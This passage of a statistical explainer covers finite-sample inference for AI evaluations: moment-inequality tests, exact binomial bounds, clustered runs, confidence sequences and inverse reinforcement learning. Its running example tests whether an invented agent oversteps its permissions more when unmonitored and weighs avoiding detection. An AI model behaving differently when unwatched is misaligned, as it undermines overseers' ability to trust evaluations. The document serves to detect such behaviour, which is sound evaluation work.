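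- The *maximum statistic* is the largest of the t_j, or zero if they are all negative.

Several small violations can add up in the sum of squares, whereas the maximum depends only on the worst one. For goal C the two standardised excesses are

t_U = √500 × (0.05 − 0.036)/√(0.036 × 0.964) ≈ 1.68,

t_M = √500 × (0.004 − 0.02)/√(0.004 × 0.996) ≈ −5.67.

The maximum statistic is therefore 1.68, and the sum of squares is 2.82.

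Whether 1.68 is surprisingly large depends on the *slack* in each inequality, the distance between the true average and its limit. If C is true and both rates are at their limits, either t_U or t_M could be large by chance. If the true rate in M is far below 0.02, only t_U can cause a false rejection, so the cutoff can be lower, just as 1.645 is enough when an identified interval is wide.

Canay and Shaikh explain why estimating the slack from the data fails. The distribution of the statistic depends on √n times the slack. An estimate of the slack has an error of roughly 1/√n, so multiplying it by √n leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows. In condition M, the estimated slack is 0.016 with a standard error of 0.0028, or 5.67 with a standard error of 1 in standardised units. A hundred times as many runs would cut the error of 0.0028 to a tenth, but the standardised slack would still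 have a standard error of 1.

Understating the slack is safe because less slack never lowers the correct cutoff. The resulting cutoff is, if anything, too high, so the test will not reject true goals too often. The main methods differ in how far they understate the slack.

### How much slack to assume

The *worst-case cutoff* assumes no slack. With two independent inequalities, the maximum statistic stays below c with probability Φ(c)², which equals 0.95 when c is about 1.95. C's maximum statistic of 1.68 is below this cutoff, so C stays in the region. The sum of squares gives the same decision, since its value of 2.82 is below its cutoff of 4.23.

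Many researchers consider this approach too cautious. Canay and Shaikh partly defend it because, in an idealised setting with normal data, no other valid test is at least as powerful against every alternative and more powerful against some. But other tests can be much more powerful than this one in many cases and only slightly less powerful in the rest, so they usually give smaller regions.

Subsampling works for single hypotheses too. In a subsample of b runs, the standardised slack is √(b/n) times as large as in the full sample. The subsamples therefore understate the slack, which makes the test conservative. The results can be poor if b is badly chosen. For goal C, subsamples of 100 runs give a cutoff of about 4.0 for the maximum statistic, twice the worst-case value. With subsamples of 50 runs, about one in seven contains no violation in U, so its estimated standard deviation is zero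 and its statistic is infinite. Because this happens in more than 5% of subsamples, the cutoff is also infinite and the tester can never reject C.

In *generalized moment selection*, which Canay and Shaikh credit to Andrews and Soares (2010), the tester first checks whether each t_j is below some negative number −κ. If it is, the tester concludes that the inequality has plenty of slack and ignores it when computing the cutoff. The tester treats every other inequality as having no slack. The threshold κ must grow with n, but more slowly than √n. An inequality with no slack is then very unlikely to produce a t_j below −κ, while one with a fixed amount of slack will eventually produce one as n grows. For typical choices of κ and b, this method has more power than subsampling in large samples against certain alternatives close to the null hypothesis.

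*Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (Chen, Christensen and Tamer, 2015) uses κ = √(ln n) for moment selection, which is about 2.49 when n = 500. Since t_M is −5.67, well below −2.49, the tester drops the inequality for M. With only the inequality for U left, the cutoff falls to 1.645, and 1.68 is just enough to reject C.

Canay and Shaikh instead give κ = ln n as an example, which is about 6.21 here. With this value, the test keeps the inequality for M, the cutoff is again 1.95, and C stays in the confidence set. Both choices of κ satisfy the theory, and the test's large-sample properties do not depend on κ, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. A smaller κ gives more power at any given sample size but makes it easier to drop an inequality by mistake.

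Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2014) proposed a *two-step method* that accounts for such mistakes. The tester first uses a small part β of the permitted error α to compute a lower confidence bound on the slack, then uses the remaining α−β to compute the cutoff as if the slack equaled this bound. A false rejection can happen only if the bound is wrong, which has probability at most β, or if the bound is right but the statistic exceeds the cutoff, which has probability at most α−β. In large samples, the total probability of a false rejection is therefore at most α.

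According to Canay and Shaikh, β = α/10 worked well in simulations, which gives β = 0.005 here. For two independent inequalities, the lower bound on each slack is 2.81 standard errors below its estimate. The standardised slack in M is therefore at least 5.67 − 2.81 = 2.86, and the bound for U is zero. With these values and the remaining error of α − β = 0.045, the cutoff is 1.695, and goal C stays in the confidence set by a margin of 0.015.

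The same cutoffs apply to A and D, whose maximum statistic is 1.92. Goal B has a statistic of 16.3, so all of these methods reject it.

| Method | Cutoff | A and D (1.92) | C (1.68) | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.95 | Kept | Kept | {A, C, D} |
| Moment selection, κ = ln n | 1.95 | Kept | Kept | {A, C, D} |
| Moment selection, κ = √(ln n) | 1.645 | Rejected | Rejected | Empty |
| Two-step, β = 0.005 | 1.695 | Rejected | Kept | {C} |

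Each method has the same large-sample guarantee of 95% point coverage. Yet for the same set of counts, the methods can give a region with three goals, one hazardous goal or no goals. An empty region would suggest that the developer's list or its rates are wrong. Testers should fix the method and its constants before they see the counts, because otherwise they could choose whichever region they prefer.

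The borderline results in the table also depend on the normal approximation. If the true rate in U is 0.05, the exact binomial probability of 18 or fewer violations in 500 runs is about 0.09, but the approximation used for t_U gives 0.046. If the true rate is 0.02, the exact probability of 18 or more is about 0.013, and the approximation gives 0.027. So the sample is weaker evidence against C, and stronger evidence against A and D, than the statistics of 1.68 and 1.92 imply.

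### Many inequalities

A goal hypothesis could limit the violation rate in a hundred test conditions instead of two. With more inequalities, it is more likely that one will look badly violated by chance, so the worst-case cutoff for the maximum statistic rises. It is 3.28 for 100 independent inequalities and 3.88 for 1,000.

Economists already work with similar numbers of inequalities. Canay's *Inference in Moment Inequality Models* mentions one application with about 500 or more and another in which the number doubles with each additional firm. One refinement of moment selection, by Andrews and Barwick (2012), uses a fixed κ and corrects the cutoff for the resulting errors, but the correction is too hard to compute for more than about ten inequalities. The two-step method remains practical because its bound on the slack has a simple formula.

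Large numbers of inequalities also undermine the usual theory, which holds their number k fixed while the sample grows. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2013) developed approximations that allow k to be far larger than n. As Canay presents it, their simplest cutoff for the maximum statistic is

z/√(1 − z²/n), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/k).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The formula needs no resampling and no estimate of how the inequalities are correlated. For n = 500 and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 1.97 for 2 inequalities, 3.33 for 100 and 3.95 for 1,000. Adding conditions to an evaluation therefore raises the cutoff fairly slowly, and a goal can still be rejected if its predicted rate is far from the observed rate in just one condition out of a thousand.

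Dropping inequalities with plenty of slack helps even more. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato drop inequality j when t_j is below minus twice a cutoff of the same form, computed with a small error level β in place of α. They then apply the formula to the number of inequalities that remain, with a slightly stricter error level to allow for mistakes in the selection. If only 2 inequalities out of 1,000 remain, the cutoff falls from 3.95 to about 2.

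### Searching for goals that fit

With four goals, the tester runs four tests, but the number grows quickly if goals can vary continuously. Suppose a goal hypothesis consists of ten numbers, such as the weights that the agent puts on finishing its task, pleasing its user and avoiding detection. A grid with 20 values for each number has about ten trillion points, and every point needs its own statistic and possibly its own cutoff. The grid also leaves out the goals between its points, so a hazardous goal may be missing from the reported region only because it was never tested.

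The tester may care about only one of the ten numbers, such as the weight on avoiding detection. The simplest approach is *projection*, which keeps a value of this weight if at least one goal with that value passes its test. Projection is valid, but Canay notes that it is generally conservative and hard to compute in many dimensions, because the tester must still search over the other nine numbers.

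Chen and colleagues replace the grid with random draws. Their method uses a measure of fit L_n(θ), such as the average log-likelihood, that is higher for candidates that make the observed data more probable. A computer draws candidates with probability proportional to exp(n·L_n(θ)) times a prior weight that the researcher chooses. The draws cluster around the identified set, so the researcher knows where to look. For a 90% region, the researcher finds the level of fit that 90% of the draws reach and keeps every candidate that fits at least as well. In large samples, this region covers the whole identified set with about 90% probability, but only for certain measures of fit, including the log-likelihood of a correctly specified model.

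They applied their methods to a model of airlines' decisions to enter markets, with 17 unknown parameters, and to a model of trade with 46. For one probability in the airline model, projection gave the uninformative range from 0 to 1. One of their methods, which works for any subset of the parameters, gave 0.49 to 0.92, and a simpler one, only for single parameters, gave 0.61 to 0.84.

Researchers can turn such draws into a 90% interval for a parameter by discarding the lowest 5% and highest 5% of its drawn values, which is standard practice when the data identify a single value. Chen and colleagues tested this shortcut in a simulation with missing data, much like an evaluation with unscored runs. The outcome was yes or no, with a true average of 0.5 among both the observed and the missing cases. They set the missing share to c/√n, with c equal to 0, 1 or 2 and sample sizes n from 100 to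 1,000, and generated 5,000 datasets for each combination. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, about 3% of the outcomes are missing.

With no missing data, the naive 90% intervals covered the true average about 90% of the time. They covered the identified set only about 66% of the time with c = 1 and about 40% with c = 2. Larger samples did not help, because the missing share shrank at the same rate as the sampling error. In the same datasets, the paper's method for subsets of the parameters covered the identified set 91% to 92% of the time.

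The naive intervals fail because the data cannot distinguish between values inside the identified set. With a flat prior, the draws spread evenly across the set, so discarding 5% of them at each end can cut off part of it. The true average in this simulation was in the middle of the set, where even the naive intervals would usually cover it, but they would not have point coverage in general. Because the design is symmetric and 34% of the intervals miss part of the set, the intervals must miss each end at least 17% of the time. They would therefore cover a true value at either end at most 83% of the time.

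## Guarantees at the actual sample size

The normal approximation behind most of these methods improves with more runs, but for rare violations its accuracy is better judged by the expected number of violations, which is np for n runs at a violation rate of p. If the true rate is 0.01, 37% of evaluations with 100 runs contain no violations and so give the useless interval [0, 0]. The percentage is the same for 10,000 runs at a rate of 0.0001, because np is again 1. Resampling the data does not help, since any resample of data with no violations also has none.

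Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations of language models to measure how often intervals based on the central limit theorem fail. They drew the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so most were far from the extremes. Even so, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Specialised evaluations are often smaller because each task is expensive to write.

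*Finite-sample validity* means a method has at least its stated coverage at the number of runs testers actually have, whatever the true rate.

### Exact bounds from counts

Suppose that n independent runs contain no violations. If the violation rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1−p)ⁿ. Testers can exclude every p for which this chance is below α, and the highest rate that remains solves (1−p)ⁿ = α:

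p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the zero-event case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With 300 clean runs and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0099. For large n, it is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, 3/n is a good approximation at 95% confidence, which for 300 runs is 0.01.

With k violations, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have probability α. It falls below the true rate only if k or fewer violations have probability less than α at the true rate. This happens with probability at most α for any sample size and any true rate. The lower bound is calculated in the same way from the probability of k or more violations. If the sample contains no violations, the lower bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this as a drawback when harmful outputs are too rare to appear in the sample.

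Bounding the rate of a rare event takes many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean run through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, puts the harm rate below 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 59% of evaluations of that size would be clean. Testers need 2,995 clean trials to push the bound below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same number for the false alarms of a detector of AI-written text.

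Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. The bounds are cautious. With 50 runs and a true rate of 0.05, even a clean record gives an upper bound of 0.058, so the bound is never below the true rate. They recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the normal approximation more carefully, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior over all rates. However, their coverage figures are averages over many true rates, and a hypothesis about a goal concerns particular rates. After a clean record, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound excludes a rate of 0.05 if there were at least 52 runs, although 6.9% of 52-run evaluations would be clean at that rate. The Bayesian bound excludes it if there were at least 58 runs, and 5.1% of 58-run evaluations would be clean. These differences are small, but only the Clopper–Pearson bound keeps the error at or below 5%.

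### Bounds with missing scores

Exact bounds also work when some runs have no score. The identified set extends from the share of runs scored as violations to the share that are either violations or unscored. Both ends are shares of independent runs, so testers can compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second. If each bound fails with probability at most α/2, the interval between them covers the whole identified set with probability at least 1−α.

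The earlier evaluation had 19 violations and 50 unscored runs out of 1,000, so the two counts are 19 and 69. The 95% interval is 0.0115 to 0.0865, close to the normal approximation's 0.011 to 0.085 for the whole set.

Missing scores raise the upper bound on the violation rate more when violations are rare. If testers make 300 runs, score 295 as clean and cannot score the other 5, the one-sided bound rises from 0.0099 to about 0.035 because they have to count all five as possible violations.

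### The invented agent with more runs

Suppose the testers now make 50 runs of the invented agent in each condition and again see no violations. Goal C implies a violation rate of at least 0.05 in the unmonitored condition U, so the chance of 50 clean runs there is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, and C stays in the region.

Under goal B, the rate is high in both conditions. The tester can pool the 100 runs and reject B, because the chance under B that all of them are clean is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Testing each condition separately is weaker here. To keep the total error at 5%, each test must use a level of 2.5%. The chance under B of 50 clean runs in one condition is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, which is too high to reject B in either condition. Rejecting B with separate tests would take 72 clean runs per condition.

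Pooling is sometimes worse. With 100 runs per condition, no violations in M and 10 in U, the pooled rate is 0.05, exactly what B allows, but the M runs alone would have excluded B. The tester therefore has to choose between the two approaches before seeing the data.

C drops out at 59 clean runs in U, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

| Clean runs per condition | Highest chance under B (both conditions) | Highest chance under C (condition U) | Highest chance under D | Region |
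|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.046 | 0.215 | 1 | {A, C, D} |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.077 | 1 | {A, C, D} |
| 59 | 0.002 | 0.0485 | 1 | {A, D} |
| 300 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 1 | {A, D} |

Goal D never drops out, because it allows a violation rate of zero in both conditions. A single unscored run or violation in U raises the number of runs needed to exclude C from 59 to 93. The test of C also uses its whole 5% error probability on condition U. For violations in M to count against C too, the two conditions must share the 5%, and at 2.5% each, excluding C takes 72 clean runs.

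These numbers depend heavily on the lowest rate that a hypothesis allows. If the tester could build a condition in which C implied a rate of at least 0.5, five clean runs would be enough, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. Kaur similarly argues that in red-teaming, where testers actively try to provoke harmful behaviour, a procedure that succeeds often against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones yields far more evidence per trial than a longer list of prompts. The tester needs grounds for the higher rate, and Kaur suggests measuring it on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. For goal C, the reference would be a model deliberately trained to overstep when unwatched, though it may still be a poor stand-in for the agent under test.

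### Bounds for averages and for solutions of optimisation problems

Some evaluations score each run on a scale, such as severity from 0 to 1, and then the binomial formula does not apply. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−α, the true average is no higher than the sample average plus

√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For a goal with k moment inequalities, the tester calculates the margin using α/k instead of α and keeps the goal if no sample average exceeds its limit by more than that margin. The set of kept goals has point coverage at any sample size. The margin grows slowly with k and is only about 1.8 times as large for 1,000 inequalities as for one.

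Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events because it allows for the largest possible variance, and rare events have a much smaller one. After 300 clean runs, its upper bound is 0.071, against 0.0099 from the exact formula. With Hoeffding's bound, goal C would leave the confidence region only after 600 clean runs. In the earlier example with 500 runs per condition, 2 violations in M and 18 in U, the margin for two inequalities is 0.061, so even goal B, whose larger excess is 0.046, would stay in the region.

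A quantity of interest may also depend on several rates at once. Horowitz and Lee (2020), in *Inference in a Class of Optimization Problems*, study a known function f(ψ) of unknown parameters ψ, where ψ must satisfy equality or inequality constraints that also involve unknown population averages μ. If μ were known, the identified interval would run from the smallest to the largest f(ψ) that the constraints allow. Their method instead confines μ to a set around the sample averages and finds the smallest and largest f(ψ) over the allowed values of both ψ and μ.

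The first theorem states that this interval contains the whole identified interval at least as often as the set around the sample averages contains μ. When that set contains μ, the search includes the true averages, so the minimum it finds cannot be too high, and the maximum cannot be too low.

For example, suppose the testers assume that the invented agent's violation rate in deployment lies between its rates in M and U, which rules out goal D. They see no violations in 59 runs in each condition. The exact 97.5% upper bound on each rate is 0.061, so the interval for the deployment rate runs from 0 to 0.061, with finite-sample coverage of at least 95%. If the assumption is wrong, this guarantee no longer holds.

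When no exact set for μ is available, Horowitz and Lee choose one by the normal approximation and then bound the error of that approximation at the actual sample size. The bound depends on unknown features of the population, and they warn that it can be loose. The *Berry–Esseen inequality*, a well-known bound for a single average, shows how loose it can be for rare events. For yes/no outcomes it limits the error in any probability that the approximation gives for the sample average to

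0.4748 · (p² + (1−p)²)/√(np(1−p)).

With 500 runs and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.09, so a tester who aims for a 5% error can be sure only that the actual error is below 14%. With p = 0.001, the formula gives 0.67, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

### An exact test by simulation

Li and Henry (2022), in *Finite-Sample Inference in Partially Identified and Incomplete Models*, use simulation to avoid both problems. In their models, which the version dated November 2026 sets out in full, an observation consists of an outcome, some known circumstances and an unobserved factor. Given the circumstances and the factor, a hypothesis θ permits a set of outcomes but need not determine which of them will occur.

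Goal C fits this description if we add a little structure. Suppose that under C, the agent meets a strong temptation, which is the unobserved factor, with probability 0.05 in each run in U, and always oversteps when it does. Without the temptation, it may or may not overstep. The violation rate is then at least 0.05, as before.

The test of a hypothesis θ has five steps:

1. Draw n values of the unobserved factor from its known distribution, as a reference sample, and attach them to the observed circumstances.
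2. Set a cost for matching each reference value to each observed outcome. The cost is zero if θ permits the match and positive if it does not.
3. Match all reference values to outcomes as cheaply as possible. The average cost is the test statistic, T_n(θ).
4. Draw a fresh sample of n unobserved values. From the outcomes that θ permits for each value, choose those that together make the test statistic as large as possible, and record the result.
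5. Repeat step 4 many times. Keep θ if T_n(θ) is no higher than the 1−α quantile of the recorded values.

If θ is true, the real unobserved factors have the same distribution as the simulated ones, and the real outcomes are among those that θ permits. The real statistic therefore cannot exceed the worst case for the real factors. Step 4 simulates this worst case, so the chance of rejecting a true θ is at most α at any sample size.

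When there are only finitely many outcomes, exact probabilities can replace the reference sample. With a cost of 1 for each forbidden match, the statistic for goal C after k violations is

T_n = max{0, 0.05 − k/n}.

A clean record gives the statistic its highest possible value, 0.05. The worst case in the simulation is an agent that never oversteps without temptation. The statistic then reaches 0.05 only if no temptation occurs in any of the n runs, which has probability 0.95ⁿ, so this test also rejects C after 59 or more clean runs. The binomial formula is quicker for a problem this simple, but the simulation also works for hypotheses that have no such formula.

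The proof places no restriction on how outcomes are selected from the permitted sets, so the selection in one run may depend on every other run. Li and Henry show why this matters by simulating shoppers who each consider at least two of three products and choose one. A platform looks at everybody's preferences and promotes whichever product it can sell to the largest share of shoppers. With 100 or more shoppers, generalized moment selection with a nominal error of 5% rejected the true preferences in 14% to 16% of simulations, while the new test rejected them in 4% to 6%. With only ten shoppers, the new test was conservative and rejected them in at most 3.2%.

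The method still needs strong assumptions. The tester must know the distribution of the unobserved factors, except for any parameters included in θ, and the factors must be independent across observations. Under goal C, the agent's optional violations may depend on one another in any way, but the temptations must arise independently. If all 59 runs start from the same prompt, the temptation could be present in all or none of them, and the guarantee fails.

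Li and Henry's test is also slow for large samples. On a 16-core desktop computer, 5,000 tests of a simple regression model, each with 1,000 simulated samples, took about 21 seconds with 100 observations and 42 minutes with 1,000. The method of Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato took at most about 91 seconds with 1,000 observations. To save time when searching over many candidates, Li and Henry first apply a more lenient test, whose cutoff is the same for every θ. This cutoff is never lower than the full test's, so a candidate that fails the lenient test would also fail the full one.

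### Runs that are not independent

Testers often run the same prompt several times or write many prompts from one template. Suppose that 5% of prompts in condition U always make the agent overstep, and the rest never do. If the testers draw 10 prompts and run each 6 times, the chance of 60 clean runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they treated the runs as independent, they would calculate this chance as 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.046, and reject goal C in most evaluations in which it is true.

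Statisticians often describe weaker dependence with an *intra-cluster correlation* ρ, which is 0 if runs from the same template are independent and 1 if they always agree. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 60 runs count as about 32 independent ones. Kaur advises against using this smaller number in the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the correction is for variances and does not give a true number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model, which lets the violation rate vary between templates, is more suitable. With an average violation rate of 0.05 and the same ρ, it gives a 12% chance of no violations in 60 runs from 6 templates. Using the corrected number of runs would give 20%, and assuming independence would give 4.6%.

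If no run produces a violation, though, the testers cannot estimate ρ, because the results do not vary. They can avoid the problem by counting prompts instead of runs. If 59 independently drawn prompts produce no violation in any of their runs, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of prompts produce at least one. The average violation rate per run cannot exceed this share, so the same limit applies to it, however strongly the runs of each prompt depend on one another. Prompts from one template would similarly count as a single trial.

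For an adaptive test, in which an expert chooses each message in response to the last, Kaur argues that the unit is the whole attempt. The choice of unit can change a published bound considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives from an automated evaluator on 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the false-positive rate, below the tolerance of 0.20 set beforehand. Counting each component separately in every operating regime gives 54 cases and a limit of 0.054, but the paper treats this figure as only descriptive.

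Developers do not always publish enough to make the choice. Kaur discusses a model card in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from the card, because it omits the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

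Whether repeated runs of a prompt are useful also depends on what the testers want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the items that could have been in the set. Repeated runs reduce all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that the choice of items adds to generalized accuracy.

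The same distinction applies to violation rates. Suppose again that 10 prompts with 6 runs each produce no violations, and that runs are independent once the prompt is fixed. The average rate for these ten prompts is below 0.049 with 95% confidence. Counting each prompt once gives a weaker bound, 0.26, for the population from which the testers drew the prompts. The second bound is the relevant one for goals B, C and D because they concern kinds of situation.

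Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each item is and how able each AI system is. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that the mixed models need additional assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of clustered questions gave correct coverage in small simulated evaluations, although the simulations generated their data from the same model. Both kinds of model can make good use of an evaluation with many successes and failures, but if there are no failures, the result depends heavily on what the model assumes about variation between prompts.

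### Stopping when the results look good

An exact bound assumes that the testers choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose they instead start with 59 runs in condition U and, if these contain a violation, continue and check again after 93, 124 and 153 runs. They stop as soon as the exact upper bound falls below 0.05, which requires no violations after 59 runs, at most one after 93, two after 124 or three after 153. Each check on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly excluding the true rate. But if the true rate is 0.05, the chance that at least one of the four checks excludes it is about 10.6%. With more checks and no limit on the number of runs, this chance approaches 100%. Retraining the system until it passes an evaluation causes a similar problem.

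*Confidence sequences* allow testers to stop at any time. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) defines them as sequences of intervals that stay valid when the analyst recalculates after every observation and uses the data to decide when to stop. An ordinary interval C_n satisfies P(θ ∈ C_n) ≥ 1−α separately for each n. A confidence sequence satisfies the stronger condition

P(θ ∈ C_n for every n) ≥ 1−α.

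*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this condition is equivalent to coverage under every possible stopping rule. If every interval contains the true value, so does the one at which the testers stop. Conversely, one possible rule is to stop at the first interval that misses the true value, so for coverage to hold under every rule, the probability of even one miss must be small.

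A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among all sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the n-th interval an error of δ_n = 6α/(π²n²). These errors add up to α, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on each side of the sample average. The method is general but inefficient for rare events, because testers would need about 4,170 clean runs to exclude a rate of 0.05.

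A method based on betting needs far fewer runs. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against goal C. After each run without a violation, the money grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. After each violation, it shrinks to a fifth. If the true violation rate is exactly 0.05, the expected factor is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. So if C is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The testers can check the total after every run and reject C as soon as it reaches 20. Applying the same kind of bet to every possible rate gives a confidence sequence.

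| Violations so far | Runs needed to exclude C, number fixed in advance | Runs needed with the betting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

In the second column, the testers must commit to one row before they start. In the third, they may use whichever row they reach first, but this requires 14 more runs after a clean record. The factors in this example suit a tester who expects a rate of about 0.01. The tester must fix the rule for choosing the factors before the runs it applies to.

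The betting method can handle dependent runs, but only if the chance of a violation under C is at least 0.05 in every run, whatever happened in earlier runs. Repeated runs of one prompt break this condition because a clean first run makes a clean second run more likely.

Some sequential methods give weaker guarantees. *Confidence Horizons* distinguishes confidence sequences that are valid in finite samples from asymptotic ones, which rely on a large-sample approximation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses past results to decide which questions to ask next. It includes a simplified algorithm that is easy to run, but the paper warns that this algorithm does not in general produce a valid confidence sequence.

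## Estimating the set of reward functions that fit observed behaviour

So far, each goal hypothesis has come from a list written before testing. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* instead watch an agent and ask which reward functions would explain its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, and researchers usually assume that the agent collects as much reward as it can. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Researchers long handled this by adding a rule that picks one, but since 2021 some have estimated the whole set, with guarantees that hold at the actual sample size.

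### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The setting is a *Markov decision process* in which an agent acts for H steps. At each step h, it is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. If it takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r_h(s, a) between −1 and 1 and moves to state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a).

Let Q_h(s, a; r) be the expected total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its observed policy. If that policy picks the action a*_h(s), the *feasible reward set* is

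R = {r : Q_h(s, a*_h(s); r) ≥ Q_h(s, a; r) for all s, a and h}.

Let R be the set of reward functions under which the agent could never do better by deviating from its policy. If we know the transition probabilities and the policy exactly, R is the identified set for the agent's reward.

For example, suppose an office agent can either ask for permission or overstep, and the episode then ends. The agent always asks. A reward function r is feasible if r(ask) ≥ r(overstep), so the rewards for asking and overstepping could be 1 and −1, 0.01 and 0, or 0 and 0. The last pair is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal under it.

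With a second step added, asking gets the task finished with probability 0.9, and overstepping always finishes it. A finished task is worth 1 more than an unfinished one, so asking is optimal if r(ask) − r(overstep) ≥ 0.1. The agent may therefore want to finish the task and still ask, if it minds overstepping enough.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that produces every feasible reward:

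r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a).

The sum runs over all next states s′. The state values V can be any numbers with V_{H+1} = 0, and the penalties A ≥ 0 can be any numbers that are zero for actions the agent takes, as long as the rewards stay between −1 and 1. Changing V shifts reward between earlier and later steps without changing which actions are best, so the set is large even in small problems.

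If the agent sometimes asks and sometimes oversteps in the same state, both actions must be equally good under any feasible reward. The feasible set is the same whether the agent oversteps in 1% of runs or 99%, so assuming exact optimality discards the violation rates that the earlier goal hypotheses depended on.

### The number of samples

In practice, researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues assume they can pick any state, action and step and observe a random next state. Computing the feasible set with the estimated probabilities gives an estimated set R̂.

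To measure its error, they first define the distance between two rewards, ‖r − r̂‖, as their largest difference at any state, action and step. The *Hausdorff distance* extends this to sets. For each reward in either set, find the closest one in the other set, and take the largest of these distances:

D(R, R̂) = max{sup_{r∈R} inf_{r̂∈R̂} ‖r − r̂‖, sup_{r̂∈R̂} inf_{r∈R} ‖r − r̂‖}.

Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples an algorithm needs to bring this distance to ε or less with probability at least 1−δ. Here δ plays the part of α. They prove that for any such algorithm there is a problem on which the expected number of samples is at least of order

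(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S).

The two terms in the last bracket come from different hard cases. In one, the algorithm has to find an unknown action that leads to a good state slightly more often than the others. In the other, the algorithm has to learn a whole distribution over next states accurately enough for every possible reward. A simple algorithm that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often needs no more samples than this, apart from logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² in both results.

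For a small problem with 12 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the expression, ignoring constants, comes to about 325 million. With the theorem's constants, the lower bound is about 78,000 samples, while the simple algorithm's guarantee requires tens of billions. If researchers take 1,000 samples of each of the 960 combinations of step, state and action, the algorithm's error bound is above 15, although two rewards can be at most 2 apart.

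Restricting the rewards shrinks the set but can make it much harder to estimate. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on which of two outcomes occurs, and its chosen action leads to one of them slightly more often than the alternative action would. The reward for that outcome must then be at least as high as for the other. A tiny error in the estimated probability can make the outcome look less likely under the chosen action, which reverses the inferred preference. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example in which the true and estimated sets stay at least 1 apart however small the error is. If the only restriction is that rewards lie between −1 and 1, small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the set.

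### From an error bound to a confidence region

The estimated set is not itself a confidence region. Suppose the true reward in the two-step example is 0 for asking, −0.12 for overstepping and 1 for a finished task. This reward is feasible because the gap between asking and overstepping is 0.12, which exceeds the required 0.1. If researchers estimate that asking succeeds with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, they will require a gap of 0.15 and exclude the true reward.

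Enlarging the estimated set solves this. Let R̂^ε contain every reward within ε of some member of R̂. If D(R, R̂) ≤ ε, each reward in R is within ε of a member of R̂, so R lies inside R̂^ε. Since D(R, R̂) ≤ ε holds with probability at least 1−δ, the enlarged set has set coverage at level 1−δ at the actual sample size. In the example, raising the reward for asking by 0.015 and lowering the reward for overstepping by the same amount gives a gap of 0.15. The true reward is therefore within 0.015 of the estimated set, and enlarging the set by that amount includes it again.

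The other half of the Hausdorff distance limits how far the region extends beyond the feasible set. Every reward in R̂^ε is within ε of one in R̂, which is within ε of one in R, so every reward in the region is within 2ε of a feasible reward.

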